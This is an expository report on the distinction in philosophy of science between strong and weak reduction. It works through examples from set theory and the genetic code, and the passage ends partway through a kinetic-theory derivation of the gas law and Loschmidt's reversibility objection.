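# Weak and strong epistemological reduction: when one theory's entailing another counts as reducing it

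## What it means to reduce one theory to another

In the philosophy of science, to reduce a theory is to account for its claims using another, usually more basic, theory. Heat is the standard example. During the nineteenth century, physicists came to hold that the heat of a gas is the motion of its molecules. They also claimed that the laws of heat, which experimenters had already worked out, follow from the laws of mechanics, which describe how bodies move. A person could accept that a hot gas is nothing but fast-moving molecules and still doubt that anyone can derive the law relating a gas's pressure to its temperature from the equations of motion.

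Mechanics has no term for temperature, so such a derivation also needs at least a statement connecting temperature with the motion of molecules. The reduction is strong if the derivation adds only connecting statements to mechanics, and weak if it also needs assumptions that belong to neither theory.

Thermodynamics, the science of heat, long seemed to be a separate discipline. Ernest Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961) set the terms for most later work on reduction. It describes how thermodynamics took volume, weight and pressure from mechanics but added temperature, heat and entropy, along with general principles that do not follow from those of mechanics. Then James Clerk Maxwell and Ludwig Boltzmann derived the gas law from assumptions about molecules, and Boltzmann interpreted the entropy principle as a statistical regularity in the behaviour of very large numbers of molecules.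 Some people drew broad conclusions from this success, for instance that warmth and other familiar qualities are not real traits of things. Nagel thought most such conclusions highly dubious because the people who drew them had paid little attention to what a reduction requires.

### Theories, entailment and levels

One theory can follow from another only if both consist of statements. Butterfield (2011), in *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience*, follows the usual practice in logic and treats a theory as a set of sentences closed under logical consequence, which means that the set contains every sentence that follows from its members. A theory that contains "all metals conduct electricity" and "copper is a metal" therefore also contains "copper conducts electricity", even if no one has written that down. A theory in this sense has infinitely many sentences, and the axioms in a textbook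 are a short list from which the rest follow.

Many philosophers prefer to think of a theory as a set of models, that is, structures in which its claims are true. Butterfield replies that anyone presenting such a set has to use language, and that the sentences need not belong to a formal language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* records a more serious complaint, that biology and neuroscience often have no full-fledged theories to reduce, only models and the like. This counts against a single account of reduction for every science, but it seems a weaker reason to stop asking what follows from what, since descriptions of mechanisms also contain claims that have logical consequences.

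A set of premises entails a conclusion if the conclusion cannot be false while all the premises are true. Premises that only make a conclusion very likely do not entail it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* points out that someone who accepts the reducing theory, the connecting statements and any further assumptions must then also accept the reduced theory, and can recover all of its successful predictions. If the reduced theory is false anywhere, at least one of those premises is also false.

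Entailment alone is a poor definition of reduction. Every theory entails itself, and an inconsistent theory entails everything, so on that definition every theory would reduce to itself and to any inconsistent theory. Two theories can also entail each other, so something other than entailment must determine which is more basic, usually the level each theory describes.

A level is a layer in a hierarchy where things at higher levels consist of things from lower levels. Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam proposed six in 1958: social groups, multicellular living things, cells, molecules, atoms and elementary particles. They expected each level to have its own branch of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology* (2018) collects the problems with this picture. Blood is nominally a tissue, yet water and vitamins belong to it directly, without first forming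 cells. Cognitive neuroscience spans several levels, and many sciences study whole organisms. The word "level" is also ambiguous, and the philosopher Mario Bunge distinguished nine meanings of it in 1960.

Reduction requires only a comparison between two theories, not a ranking of all the sciences. One theory is lower-level than another if it describes the parts of the things that the other describes. The kinetic theory of gases, for example, is lower-level than thermodynamics because it treats a gas as a collection of moving molecules. Sometimes the more basic theory is only more general. Newton's mechanics, which covers both falling stones and orbiting planets, absorbed Galileo's laws of falling bodies without describing the parts of anything.

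### Ontological, methodological and epistemological reduction

The claim that heat is molecular motion is an ontological reduction, meaning that it concerns what exists. In biology, the corresponding idea is that an organism consists of nothing but molecules and their interactions, so no biological difference can occur without a physical one (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reductionism in Biology*, 2008). Most biologists and philosophers now accept some version of this.

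Methodological reductionism is the advice to study a system at the lowest possible level, for example by taking a cell apart and looking for the molecular causes of what it does. A biologist can believe that organisms are wholly molecular and still reject this advice, arguing that researchers who do only molecular experiments overlook features that appear only in the whole.

Epistemological reduction relates one piece of knowledge, whether a theory, law or explanation, to another. An example is the claim that the laws of heat follow from mechanics. The distinction between strong and weak reduction is also epistemological. The encyclopedia's entry on biology uses "epistemic" rather than "epistemological", and Hüttemann and Love, in *Reduction*, include questions of research method in this kind of reduction. According to both works, one kind of reduction does not in any simple way imply another.

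The genetic code is a case where ontological reduction holds and epistemological reduction fails. Cells build proteins by reading genetic instructions in three-letter units called codons, and the code matches the 64 codons to 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Only molecules take part in this process. According to *Non-Standard Genetic Codes Define New Concepts for Protein Engineering*, 20 enzymes establish the matching by loading each amino acid onto carrier molecules that recognise particular codons. The codon CUG stands for the amino acid leucine in most organisms but for serine in several fungi. The same paper reports 34 known alterations of the code, and *Frozen Accident Pushing 50* adds that some of the changes arose in parallel in different groups of organisms.

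The laws of chemistry are the same in those fungi as everywhere else, so if the laws entailed that CUG stands for leucine, no organism could read it as serine. Defining "codon" and "stands for" in chemical terms would not help, because the definitions would also be the same for every organism. Organisms read CUG differently because their lineages happened to inherit different enzymes and carriers. Adding a description of an organism's enzymes and carriers to the premises does make the assignment follow for that organism, but the description is neither a law of chemistry nor a definition.

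One could fairly object that "CUG stands for leucine" is false as a universal statement, so true premises cannot entail it. But the laws of chemistry also do not entail the true, restricted statement "Human cells read CUG as leucine", unless the definition of a human cell includes the usual enzymes. In that case, the definition supplies the information missing from the laws.

Chemistry may still have influenced the genetic code. *Thawing out frozen metabolic accidents* describes Francis Crick's "frozen accident" view, on which early life fixed the code and any large later change would have disrupted too many proteins at once. But related amino acids tend to sit next to each other in the codon table, and chemical attraction between amino acids and their codons is one of several proposed reasons. If that proposal is right, chemistry explains why some assignments were likelier than others, but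 it does not entail the actual assignments.

Philosophers more often illustrate the point with chemistry and physics, where the failure is harder to establish. According to one argument, chemistry does not reduce to physics because quantum chemistry is not fully quantum. It relies on the Born–Oppenheimer methods, which chemists use to solve the quantum equations for molecules by treating the heavy nuclei separately from the light electrons, and these methods are said to violate Heisenberg's uncertainty relations. Huggett, Ladyman and Thébault (2024) examined the reasoning behind the methods and found it consistent and fully quantum mechanical. Their result removes one argument against the reduction, but it falls some way short of carrying the reduction out.

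### Nagel's two requirements

Nagel defined reduction as a kind of explanation, in which a theory explains another theory, or a set of experimental laws, that scientists had usually established in a different field. He relied on an account of explanation that philosophers call the covering-law or deductive-nomological model, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out in 1948. To explain an event, on this model, is to deduce a statement of it from laws together with the initial conditions. Why did a stone fall 19.6 metres in two seconds? Because it started from rest, air resistance was negligible, and bodies near the ground accelerate at about 9.8 metres per second squared. From these premises the distance follows. Nagel's step was to put a law in the place of the event, so that one explains the law of fall by deducing it from Newton's laws and facts about the Earth. The explanations then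 chain together: if mechanics explains the gas law, and the gas law explains why a tyre hardens in the sun, mechanics explains the tyre. (Whether a deduction always explains its conclusion is a separate and disputed matter.)

Other accounts define reduction differently. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism* traces an earlier one to Rudolf Carnap and Otto Neurath, who in the 1920s and 1930s understood reduction as translating the statements of every science into one common language. In 1956, John Kemeny and Oppenheim proposed that a new theory reduces an old one if it explains every observation the old one explained, and does so more systematically. But their condition does not connect the two theories to each other, so it gives an engineer no reason, based on the new theory, to keep trusting the old one's equations. A derivation does provide such a reason, which is probably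 the main attraction of Nagel's account, even for readers who doubt his view of explanation.

In some reductions, the two theories share a vocabulary. Galileo's laws and Newton's both describe distances, times and accelerations, so reducing Galileo's laws to Newton's theory requires no new terms. Nagel called such reductions homogeneous and thought they raised no special logical puzzles. He concentrated on heterogeneous reductions, where the reduced theory uses terms that the reducing theory lacks.

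Nagel imagines a person who has learned what temperature is entirely from mercury thermometers. Told that some substance melts at fifteen thousand degrees, this person is baffled, because mercury vaporises a little above 350 °C. The confusion clears up once the person learns that other instruments register the same state of a body in other ways, such as by a change in electrical resistance. The kinetic theory is harder to understand. The temperature of a gas is supposed to be the mean kinetic energy of its molecules, yet a single molecule has no temperature, and people who say that the milk is at 10 °C are surely not talking about molecules. Nagel answered that a term gets its meaning from the procedures of the science that uses it, and keeps that meaning after the reduction. A physicist may redefine "temperature" as molecular energy, but must then add that bodies with a temperature in the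 old sense also have it in the new sense. Without that addition, the sentence derived from the kinetic theory looks like the gas law but means something else.

Behind this stands a rule of logic. Apart from some unimportant exceptions, no term can appear in the conclusion of a deduction unless it appears in the premises. The exceptions are easy to produce. "Snow is white" entails "snow is white or gases expand when heated". But it equally entails "snow is white or gases shrink when heated", so the new term does no work, and no step of this sort could deliver a law about temperature. Nagel therefore set two formal requirements for a heterogeneous reduction:

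- Connectability: there must be assumptions linking each term that the reducing theory lacks to terms that it has.
- Derivability: with the help of those assumptions, all the laws of the reduced science must follow from the reducing theory.

Mechanics and some assumptions about molecules yield the equation *pV* = 2*E*/3, where *p* is the pressure of a gas, *V* its volume and *E* the kinetic energy of its molecules. The gas law of Boyle and Charles is *pV* = *kT*, where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is constant for a given mass of gas. *T* does not appear in the mechanical equation. Adding the statement that 2*E*/3 = *kT* connects the two equations and lets us derive the gas law. Hüttemann and Love give the wave theory of light as another example. Once physicists had identified light with a kind of electromagnetic radiation, the laws of light's propagation seemed to follow from Maxwell's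 equations.

Derivability guarantees connectability, but the reverse is not true. A physicist might use a linking statement to rewrite a law of heat in mechanical terms and find that the rewritten law does not follow from mechanics. Nagel listed connectability separately because so much of the difficulty lies there. He left partly open whether the linking statements, or bridge principles, are definitions or factual discoveries.

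Nagel did not require a reduction to derive every law that the reduced science uses. Astronomers rely on the laws of optics when they use telescopes, but astronomy only borrows those laws, so reducing it to mechanics would not require deriving them. He admitted that his account presupposes a full and explicit statement of both theories, which working scientists rarely provide, and he called this an ideal demand. Because of this large idealization, the verdict on a real case often depends on how someone has chosen to write the theories down. Nagel added further conditions, such as independent evidence for the premises, to rule out trivial derivations.

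### Which way "reduces to" runs

Physicists commonly use the phrase "reduces to" in the opposite direction from philosophers. In Newtonian mechanics, a body of mass *m* and speed *v* has momentum *mv*. In special relativity, its momentum is *mv*/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²), where *c* is the speed of light. The two differ by about half a percent at a tenth of the speed of light, and the relativistic formula approaches *mv* as *v*/*c* shrinks towards zero. Physicists say that special relativity reduces to Newtonian mechanics in this limit, meaning that it simplifies to it. Philosophers instead say that Newtonian mechanics reduces to special relativity, meaning that the older theory can be brought back (Latin *reducere*) to the newer one as its source.

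Butterfield credits Thomas Nickles with stressing this contrast in 1973. Nickles also argued that the physicists' relation is more than the reverse of the philosophers' relation. It covers various links between theories, which physicists value as guides to building a new theory and as checks on it. Butterfield suspects that many of Nagel's critics thought he was describing the physicists' relation, and so faulted him for failing at something he had not attempted.

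From here on, this report uses "reduces to" as philosophers do, so the reduced theory, T2, reduces to the reducing theory, T1. T1 is usually the lower-level or more general theory, and T2 is usually the higher-level or older one. Authors disagree about these labels as well as about the direction of the verb. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on physics numbers the theories this way, but Butterfield calls the reduced theory T1 when he introduces the philosophers' usage.

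## Strong and weak reduction defined

Nagel required the laws of T2 to follow from T1 with the help of further assumptions, which can be of very different kinds. In *Chemistry vs. Physics, the Reduction Myth, and the Unity of Science*, Liegener and Del Re summarise his model as holding that one theory reduces to another if it is a logical consequence of the other, or of the other "plus some additional assumptions". Martin Mahner and Mario Bunge separate these two cases in Definition 3.11 of their *Foundations of Biophilosophy* (1997, pp. 114–116), which in substance runs as follows.

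Let T1 and T2 be theories with overlapping reference classes. Let D be a set of reductive definitions, and let A be a set of subsidiary hypotheses that neither theory contains. Then:

- T2 is strongly (or fully) reducible to T1 if T1 ∪ D ⊨ T2.
- T2 is weakly (or partially) reducible to T1 if T1 ∪ D ∪ A ⊨ T2.

The sign ∪ pools sets of sentences, and ⊨ means "entails".

A theory's reference class is the collection of things it is about. Thermodynamics and mechanics both refer to bodies of gas, so their classes overlap. The overlap requirement matters because quite different things often obey the same equation. A mass *m* on a spring of stiffness *k* obeys *mx*″ + *kx* = 0, where *x* is the displacement and *x*″ the acceleration. The charge *q* in a circuit with a coil of inductance *L* and a capacitor of capacitance *C* obeys *Lq*″ + *q*/*C* = 0. If someone "defines" charge as displacement,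 inductance as mass and 1/*C* as stiffness, the circuit law follows from the spring law at once. But nobody would say that this relabelling reduces the theory of circuits to the theory of springs, and the overlap requirement rules it out because no circuit is a spring.

The definitions in D express terms of T2 using terms of T1. A definition in the strict sense is a decision about words, so it cannot turn out false and adds no information about the world. Whatever T1 and D jointly entail was already in T1 under another description, which is why a strong reduction can claim to rest on T1 alone. (Many philosophers doubt that "temperature is mean molecular energy" is a definition in this sense.)

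The hypotheses in A make claims about the world. They cannot already be in T1, or adding them would be unnecessary, and they cannot be in T2, or the derivation would assume part of what it is meant to derive. Mahner and Bunge count ray optics as strongly reducible to wave optics, and the kinetic theory of gases as only weakly reducible to mechanics.

Bunge had drawn the distinction twenty years earlier in *Levels and reduction* (1977), an article for physiologists, where he called the two relations "full or straight" and "partial or roundabout" reduction. He dismissed the wholesale rejection of reduction as obscurantist and the radical programme as quixotic, and settled on the moderate aim of partially reducing each level to the one below. Liegener and Del Re report a later view of his that fits this position, that a chemical system has physical components but also has emergent but explainable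 properties as a system. Bunge returned to the subject in "The Power and Limits of Reduction", a chapter of Agazzi's collection *The Problem of Reductionism in Science* (1991).

### A toy derivation

Suppose T1's only law is that every P is Q. Its vocabulary also includes R, but it has no law about R. D defines F as P, and G as both Q and R. T2's only law is that every F is G.

Substituting the definitions turns T2's law into "every P is both Q and R", but T1 establishes only that every P is Q. In a world whose only object is P and Q but not R, T1 is true, the definitions hold as they do in every world, and T2 is false. So T1 and D do not entail T2.

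Now let A contain the assumption that every P is R. The proof takes four steps:

1. Take any F. By the definition of F, it is P.
2. By T1, it is Q.
3. By A, it is R.
4. It is therefore both Q and R, which by the definition of G makes it G.

In a concrete example, P means "made of copper", Q means "conducts electricity" and R means "bends without breaking". F is a wiremaker's word for copper stock, and G is the grade "fit for wire". A theory of conduction entails that copper stock conducts electricity, but not that it is fit for wire, because the theory contains nothing about bending.

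Whether the reduction is weak or strong depends on how one defines G and what one includes in T1. Defining G as Q alone makes the reduction strong, but then "fit for wire" no longer means what the wiremaker meant by it. Adding "copper bends without breaking" to T1 also makes the reduction strong, but it is then a reduction to a larger theory. Every weak reduction to T1 is a strong reduction to T1 and A combined, so calling a reduction weak or strong conveys little until one has specified what T1 contains.

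T2 lacks the terms P and R, so it does not contain the assumption that every P is R, but T2 and D together entail it. The assumption is exactly the part of T2 that T1 could not supply, restated in T1's vocabulary. This is harmless if someone has bent copper and seen that the assumption holds. But if the only reason to believe it is that T2 cannot be derived without it, the derivation achieves very little. A rule that allowed any assumption would make weak reduction trivial.

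### Arithmetic in set theory

Clean strong reductions are easiest to find in mathematics, where the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy names logic and set theory as the two theories to which a reductionist might try to reduce any other. Set theory, which is about collections and their members, has no term for "zero" or "successor" (the next number), but the usual axioms of arithmetic use both. According to those axioms, zero is a number, every number has a successor that is also a number, zero is not a successor, and different numbers have different successors. The axioms also include an induction axiom, under which any set that contains zero and the successor of each number in it contains all the numbers.

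John von Neumann's definitions supply the missing terms. Zero is the empty set. The successor of *n* is the set that contains *n* and every member of *n*. So 1 is {0}, 2 is {0, 1} and 3 is {0, 1, 2}. A number is anything that belongs to every set that contains zero and the successor of each of its members.

The axioms become theorems about sets. Zero is not a successor, because the successor of *n* has *n* as a member and the empty set has no members. Induction follows almost immediately from the definition of "number". For the axiom about different successors, suppose that *n* and *m* are different but have the same successor. Then *n* belongs to the successor of *m* without being *m*, so *n* is a member of *m*. By the same reasoning, *m* is a member of *n*. Standard set theory has an axiom that rules out two sets being members of each other, so this is impossible. Further definitions give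 addition and multiplication, and the set A stays empty.

Whether arithmetic reduces strongly or weakly depends on which theory is T1. Standard set theory has an axiom that an infinite set exists. In *Principia Mathematica* (1910–1913), Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell wanted to derive arithmetic from logic, but they did not think logic could guarantee that infinitely many things exist. They therefore made the axiom of infinity an explicit hypothesis of the theorems that needed it. Under Definition 3.11, their reduction of arithmetic to logic is weak, while the reduction to set theory is strong.

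More than one set of definitions works. Ernst Zermelo took the successor of *n* to be the set whose only member is *n*, so that 2 is {1} and 3 is {2}. The axioms of arithmetic follow under his definitions too. The number 1 is a member of 3 under von Neumann's definitions but not under Zermelo's, though no sentence of arithmetic is about whether one number is a member of another. A strong reduction therefore requires that at least one adequate set of definitions D exists.

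In *What Numbers Could Not Be* (1965), Paul Benacerraf argued that numbers are not sets at all, because nothing could make one scheme right and the other wrong. If he is right, arithmetic and set theory do not share referents, which is a problem under the overlap clause. The derivation would still be valid, and logicians would still call it an interpretation of arithmetic in set theory, but it would be uncomfortably similar to the case of the circuit and the spring for anyone who wanted a reduction.

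### How the two relations behave

Every strong reduction also satisfies the definition of a weak one, because if T1 and D entail T2, they still do when A is added, and A may also be empty. When people contrast the two, they usually mean reductions that are merely weak, where T2 follows with A but not without it.

A weak reduction of T2 also provides a strong reduction of a conditional. If T1, D and A together entail T2, then T1 and D alone entail "if A, then T2". In the toy case, T1 and D entail that if every P is R, then every F is G. A critic who rejects A can accept the conditional and still deny T2. Whitehead and Russell used the axiom of infinity as the antecedent of such conditionals.

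T1 can weakly reduce two theories that contradict each other. If A instead contains "some P is not R", then T1, D and A together entail "some F is not G", the denial of T2. Both assumptions are compatible with T1, so the weak reducibility of T2 to T1 is not in itself a reason to prefer T2 to its denial. The reason has to come from evidence for A. Strong reduction does not allow this, because T1 and D cannot entail both T2 and its denial if they are consistent.

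The two relations also differ when T2 turns out to be false. Under a strong reduction, T1 must then be false too, because the definitions cannot be false. Under a merely weak reduction, A may be false instead. A wiremaker who finds a brittle batch of copper has refuted "all copper stock is fit for wire" but has no evidence against the theory of conduction.

Reductions can be chained. Suppose T2 follows from T1 with the help of D1 and A1, and a third theory, T3, follows from T2 with the help of D2 and A2. Then T3 follows from T1 with all four sets added. If T3's terms are defined in T2's vocabulary, and T2's terms in T1's, then T3's terms can be defined in T1's vocabulary by substitution. A chain of strong reductions is therefore strong. The auxiliary assumptions, however, accumulate. If each of three links rests on an independent assumption with a 90% chance of being true, the chance that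 all three assumptions are true is about 73%.

They must also be consistent with one another and with T1, and checking each link separately doesn't establish this. A physicist might derive the equations for flowing water from the mechanics of molecules, with some assumptions about collisions. An engineer might then derive a law of waves from the flow equations by assuming that water is continuous at every scale. Nothing in the flow equations contradicts this assumption, but the theory of molecules does. The combined premises are therefore inconsistent, even though each derivation is sound on its own. The natural repair is a weaker assumption, for instance that water behaves as if it were continuous at the scale of the waves.

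Unless the chain is repaired, it is worthless, because its premises are inconsistent and so entail every statement. From any statement X one may infer "X or Y", whatever Y is, and if the premises also include the denial of X, Y follows. Even a consistent T1 would "reduce" every theory if an assumption in A contradicted it. Any sensible use of the definition must therefore require that T1, D and A are consistent together.

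Bunge's moderate programme in *Levels and reduction* forbids skipping intermediate levels. But if every step in a chain of reductions exists, so does a derivation straight from the bottom to the top, so the ban can hardly be a point of logic. It makes better sense as advice to researchers, who will find it much easier to discover and test the assumptions one step at a time.

### Restriction, merger and replacement

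Mahner and Bunge place reduction between two other relations, restriction (Definition 3.10) and merger (Definition 3.12). Restricting a theory means keeping its concepts but applying it to only some of the things it covers, as when Newton's mechanics is restricted to planets. In the toy case, "every P that is also R is Q" is a restriction of T1's law, and T1 entails it without definitions or extra assumptions. If entailment were enough for strong reduction, every restriction would count as one. But a restriction lacks what makes a reduction interesting, because it neither connects new vocabulary to T1 nor accounts for an independently established theory.

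A merger joins two theories as premises of a third, which neither of them entails. Bunge calls the statements that join them glue formulas, and these use concepts from both theories. In the early twentieth century, biologists merged Darwin's theory of natural selection with Mendel's genetics, and neither reduced to the other.

The border between a merger and a weak reduction is less firm than the two definitions suggest. It is natural to say that T2 reduces weakly to T1 if A consists of one or two modest hypotheses, but if A is itself a substantial theory, T2 follows from a combination of theories, and crediting T1 alone would be misleading. Liegener and Del Re discuss a case close to this border, Monique Lévy's proposal that chemistry relates to physics through "reduction by synthesis", in which the two overlap, physics takes in new concepts from chemistry, and an interdisciplinary field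 forms, dominated by physics. They object that "reduction" then becomes imprecise and little more than a historical remark. Their objection seems fair, and "merger" would be the better word.

When a new theory replaces an old one, scientists discard the old one instead of deriving it from the new one. Eighteenth-century chemists held that burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory does not entail this, even with additional premises, and chemists dropped phlogiston. Paul Feyerabend thought that many supposed reductions were really replacements, since rival theories may not "share any element of meaning". On that view, Liegener and Del Re say, one should speak of transitions between theories. But they observe that scientists kept working in the reduced field in the standard cases, such as thermodynamics after statistical mechanics and physical optics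 after Maxwell. This is some evidence that the older theories were not replaced, though it shows only that scientists still found them useful, and people can use a theory they believe to be false.

### Two meanings of "partial"

Mahner and Bunge use "partial" as a synonym for "weak". A partial reduction in their sense may derive every law of T2, but only with the extra premises A. Others call a reduction partial when it derives only some of T2's laws. If the toy T2 had a second law, that every F is H, with H meaning Q, then T1 and D would entail this law without A but would still not entail that every F is G. T1 would therefore reduce half of T2 without extra premises and all of T2 with them, and someone might call the reduction partial for either reason.

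The two meanings are easy to confuse in arguments about chemistry. Liegener and Del Re quote a 1944 quantum chemistry textbook that treats chemical questions as "problems in applied mathematics", provided that quantum theory is right. This implies both that chemists need no premises beyond physics and mathematics and that those premises can explain every part of chemistry. Liegener and Del Re dispute the second implication. They accept that one can explain a substance's magnetic properties by the magnetic moments of its molecules, and those moments by the molecules' electronic structure. They say this works because the concept of a magnetic moment treats its bearer as a point, so it applies to both electrons and whole molecules. A similar approach would fail for reactivity, acidity or aromaticity (the special stability of certain ring-shaped molecules).

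Their argument does not prove that acidity cannot be defined in physical terms. If one method fails, another might work. The argument also does not affect the first implication. Even the account of magnetism, which they regard as a success, could turn out to need assumptions that quantum mechanics does not contain.

### Other uses of "strong" and "weak"

The terms "strong" and "weak" reduction are also used in senses other than those of Definition 3.11. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, lists a "continuum of strong to weak reduction" that does without bridge laws, and credits it to Paul Churchland (1979) and John Bickle (1997). On their approach, one builds a counterpart of T2 inside T1 and asks how closely it resembles the original. The reduction is weak if the resemblance is poor, which suggests that T2 was largely mistaken. In Mahner and Bunge's sense, a weak reduction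 can recover T2 exactly, and calling it weak does not imply that T2 is mistaken.

In *The mind as a computational system*, Adami (1985) defines a "strong Reduction" as one whose translation rules preserve explanations, and so preserve what he calls nomological necessity. For example, "All elephants are grey" and "Clyde is an elephant" together explain why Clyde is grey. If the rules turned these premises into "apple" and "happy", nothing about Clyde would follow. Following Jerry Fodor, Adami argues that translating psychology into neurology fails this test, because the translated sentences no longer show what a person's thoughts are about. This objection is to the translation, so it concerns D, and extra assumptions in A would not answer it. A theory that failed Adami's test in this way would therefore probably not be even weakly reducible in Mahner and Bunge's sense.

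Palacios (2024), in *Reducción interteórica en física*, doubts that any single definition of reduction should be preferred in every case. She treats reduction as a family of models that serve different goals, some about knowledge and others about what exists, and holds that the best model for a particular case depends on the goals there. On this view, Definition 3.11 is one option among several, suited to finding out which premises a derivation needs.

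Philosophers also call emergence weak or strong, where emergence is roughly the appearance of properties in a whole that its parts lack. Kistler's *Material Mind* discusses weak emergence and a strong emergence that consists in the impossibility of deduction. Strong emergence therefore rules out a deduction, whereas strong reduction requires one that works without the help of A. The two are still not exact opposites. A property whose laws follow from T1 only with the help of A is not strongly reducible, but its laws are still deducible, so whether it counts as strongly emergent depends on which premises the deduction may use. Butterfield avoids the conflict by defining emergence as behaviour that is novel and robust relative to some comparison class. He takes reduction to be deduction with the aid of definitions, which is the strong relation, and argues that emergence in his sense can occur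 with or without it.

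## A weak reduction worked through: gases and mechanics

Mahner and Bunge's example of a merely weak reduction was the kinetic theory of gases. The theory's best-known result is the gas law, *pV* = *kT*, and its derivation from mechanics fits on a page. Half of the derivation's premises are neither laws of motion nor definitions.

### Deriving the gas law

A rectangular box of volume *V* holds *N* molecules, each of mass *m*, so the number per unit volume is *n* = *N*/*V*. T1 is Newton's mechanics and T2 is the gas law. The derivation below gives the pressure on one wall, which is perpendicular to the *x*-direction. A molecule's speed is *v*, the component of its velocity toward the wall is *vₓ*, and angle brackets mark an average over all the molecules.

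1. The gas consists of molecules that are tiny compared with the distances between them and exert forces only on impact. They and the walls are smooth and perfectly elastic (A).
2. A molecule that hits the wall therefore bounces back with *vₓ* reversed and its sideways motion unchanged. Its momentum changes by 2*mvₓ*, and by Newton's laws the wall receives an equal and opposite amount (T1).
3. The pressure on the wall is the average momentum it receives per unit of area and time (D).
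4. Molecules of every velocity are equally common in all parts of the box (A). In a short time Δ*t*, those approaching at *vₓ* reach the wall if they start within a distance *vₓ*Δ*t* of it, so an area *S* of wall receives all those in a volume *Svₓ*Δ*t*. If there are *n*(*vₓ*) of them per unit volume, they deliver a momentum of 2*mvₓ* × *n*(*vₓ*)*Svₓ*Δ*t*, which adds 2*m* *n*(*vₓ*)*vₓ*² to the pressure.
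5. The motion of the molecules favours no direction (A). Half of them are then approaching the wall, and their contributions add up to *p* = *nm*⟨*vₓ*²⟩. The average is the same for the other two directions, and the three averages sum to ⟨*v*²⟩, so *p* = (1/3)*nm*⟨*v*²⟩.
6. Multiplying by *V* gives *pV* = (1/3)*Nm*⟨*v*²⟩. The total kinetic energy *E* is *N* × ½*m*⟨*v*²⟩, so *pV* = 2*E*/3.
7. The bridge principle for temperature is 2*E*/3 = *kT* (D). Therefore *pV* = *kT*.

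The derivation ignores collisions between molecules, which is harmless because one can choose Δ*t* so short that hardly any molecule hits another on its way to the wall. If step 7 is a factual discovery rather than a definition, the derivation needs one more assumption about the world.

For a single molecule, step 7 amounts to ½*m*⟨*v*²⟩ = (3/2)*k*_B*T*, where *k*_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. A nitrogen molecule has a mass of 4.65 × 10⁻²⁶ kg, so at 300 K the root-mean-square speed, √⟨*v*²⟩, is about 517 metres per second. If 28 grams of nitrogen fill 24.6 litres, then *nm*, the density, is 1.14 kg per cubic metre. Step 5 gives a pressure of about 101,000 pascals, almost exactly one atmosphere. The agreement does not test the theory, because the speed came from the temperature through step 7. A test needs an independent measurement of molecular speeds, such as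 the one Otto Stern made in 1920 with a beam of silver atoms.

Nagel used one statistical assumption in place of steps 4 and 5. He divided the box into many small volumes and the range of possible velocities into equal intervals. He then assumed that each molecule is equally likely to occupy any combination of volume and interval, whatever the others are doing, subject to conditions such as the total energy of the gas. He admitted that people speak loosely when they say that thermodynamics reduces to mechanics, since the reducing theory also contains hypotheses about molecules. He thought they probably say it because Newton's axioms are the most general part of that theory. Under Definition 3.11, the reduction is strong if T1 is the kinetic theory, which already contains steps 1, 4 and 5, and weak if T1 is mechanics alone.

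A cleverer proof cannot make this reduction strong. Suppose every nitrogen molecule moves back and forth between the left and right walls at 517 metres per second, each in its own lane, so that no two ever meet. Newton's laws allow this to go on forever. The temperature, by step 7, is still 300 K. But ⟨*vₓ*²⟩ now equals ⟨*v*²⟩, so the pressure is three atmospheres on the left and right walls and zero on the other four. The gas law is therefore false of this gas, even though mechanics and both definitions are true of it.

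### Why gases settle down

Steps 4 and 5 are true of a gas that has settled into equilibrium. Thermodynamics also implies that gases do settle into equilibrium. Gas released in one corner of a box soon fills the box, and nobody has seen it gather in the corner again. If mechanics entailed that gases reach equilibrium, steps 4 and 5 would not be extra assumptions for any gas left alone for long enough.

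In 1872 Boltzmann tried to explain the settling with an equation for *f*(*t*, *x*, *v*), a smoothed count of the molecules near position *x* with velocities near *v* at time *t*. In suitable units it is:

∂*f*/∂*t* + *v*·∇*f* = ∫∫ (*f*′*f*₁′ − *f f*₁) [(*v* − *v*₁)·*ω*]₊ d*ω* d*v*₁

The second term on the left accounts for molecules moving from place to place. The right-hand side sums the effect of collisions between molecules with velocities *v* and *v*₁ over every *v*₁ and every direction *ω* of the line between their centres. The square bracket is the speed at which the two approach each other, or zero if they are separating. The product *f f*₁, where *f*₁ is the density at velocity *v*₁, measures how often collisions knock molecules out of velocity *v*. The primes mark the pairs of velocities that a collision turns into *v* and *v*₁, so *f*′*f*₁′ measures how often collisions knock molecules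 into velocity *v*.

The products depend on an extra assumption. Counting future collisions exactly requires the joint density of pairs of molecules, *f*₂. Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics* that the laws of motion give an equation for *f* that contains *f*₂, an equation for *f*₂ that contains the joint density of triples, and so on. Boltzmann stopped at the first equation by replacing *f*₂ with *f f*₁. This is correct if molecules about to collide are statistically independent, meaning that the velocity of one carries no information about the velocity of the other. Physicists call this assumption molecular chaos, or the *Stosszahlansatz*.

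Boltzmann then considered the quantity *H* = ∫ *f* log *f* d*x* d*v*, which is the entropy of the gas with its sign reversed. Write *a* for *f*′*f*₁′ and *b* for *f f*₁. For an isolated gas, the equation implies that *H* changes at the rate

d*H*/d*t* = −¼ ∫ (*a* − *b*)(log *a* − log *b*) [(*v* − *v*₁)·*ω*]₊

where the integral runs over all positions, velocities and directions. If *a* is larger than *b*, its logarithm is larger too, so the two differences always have the same sign and their product is never negative. *H* can therefore fall or stay constant, but it cannot rise. This is the H-theorem. *H* stays constant only when *a* = *b* for every collision, which requires the velocities at each place to follow Maxwell's bell-shaped distribution. Measured relative to the gas's overall drift, that distribution favours no direction, as step 5 requires.

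### Reversing the velocities

In 1876 Josef Loschmidt objected that no such result could follow from mechanics. His argument is a proof that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable:

1. Suppose that the positions *xᵢ*(*t*) of the molecules obey Newton's laws from time 0 to time *τ*. Let *yᵢ*(*t*) = *xᵢ*(*τ* − *t*), so that every molecule retraces its path with its velocity reversed. Acceleration involves time twice, so the two minus signs cancel, and each molecule has the same acceleration as before at each place. The forces depend only on positions, and an elastic collision run backwards is still an elastic collision. The reversed motion therefore obeys Newton's laws too.
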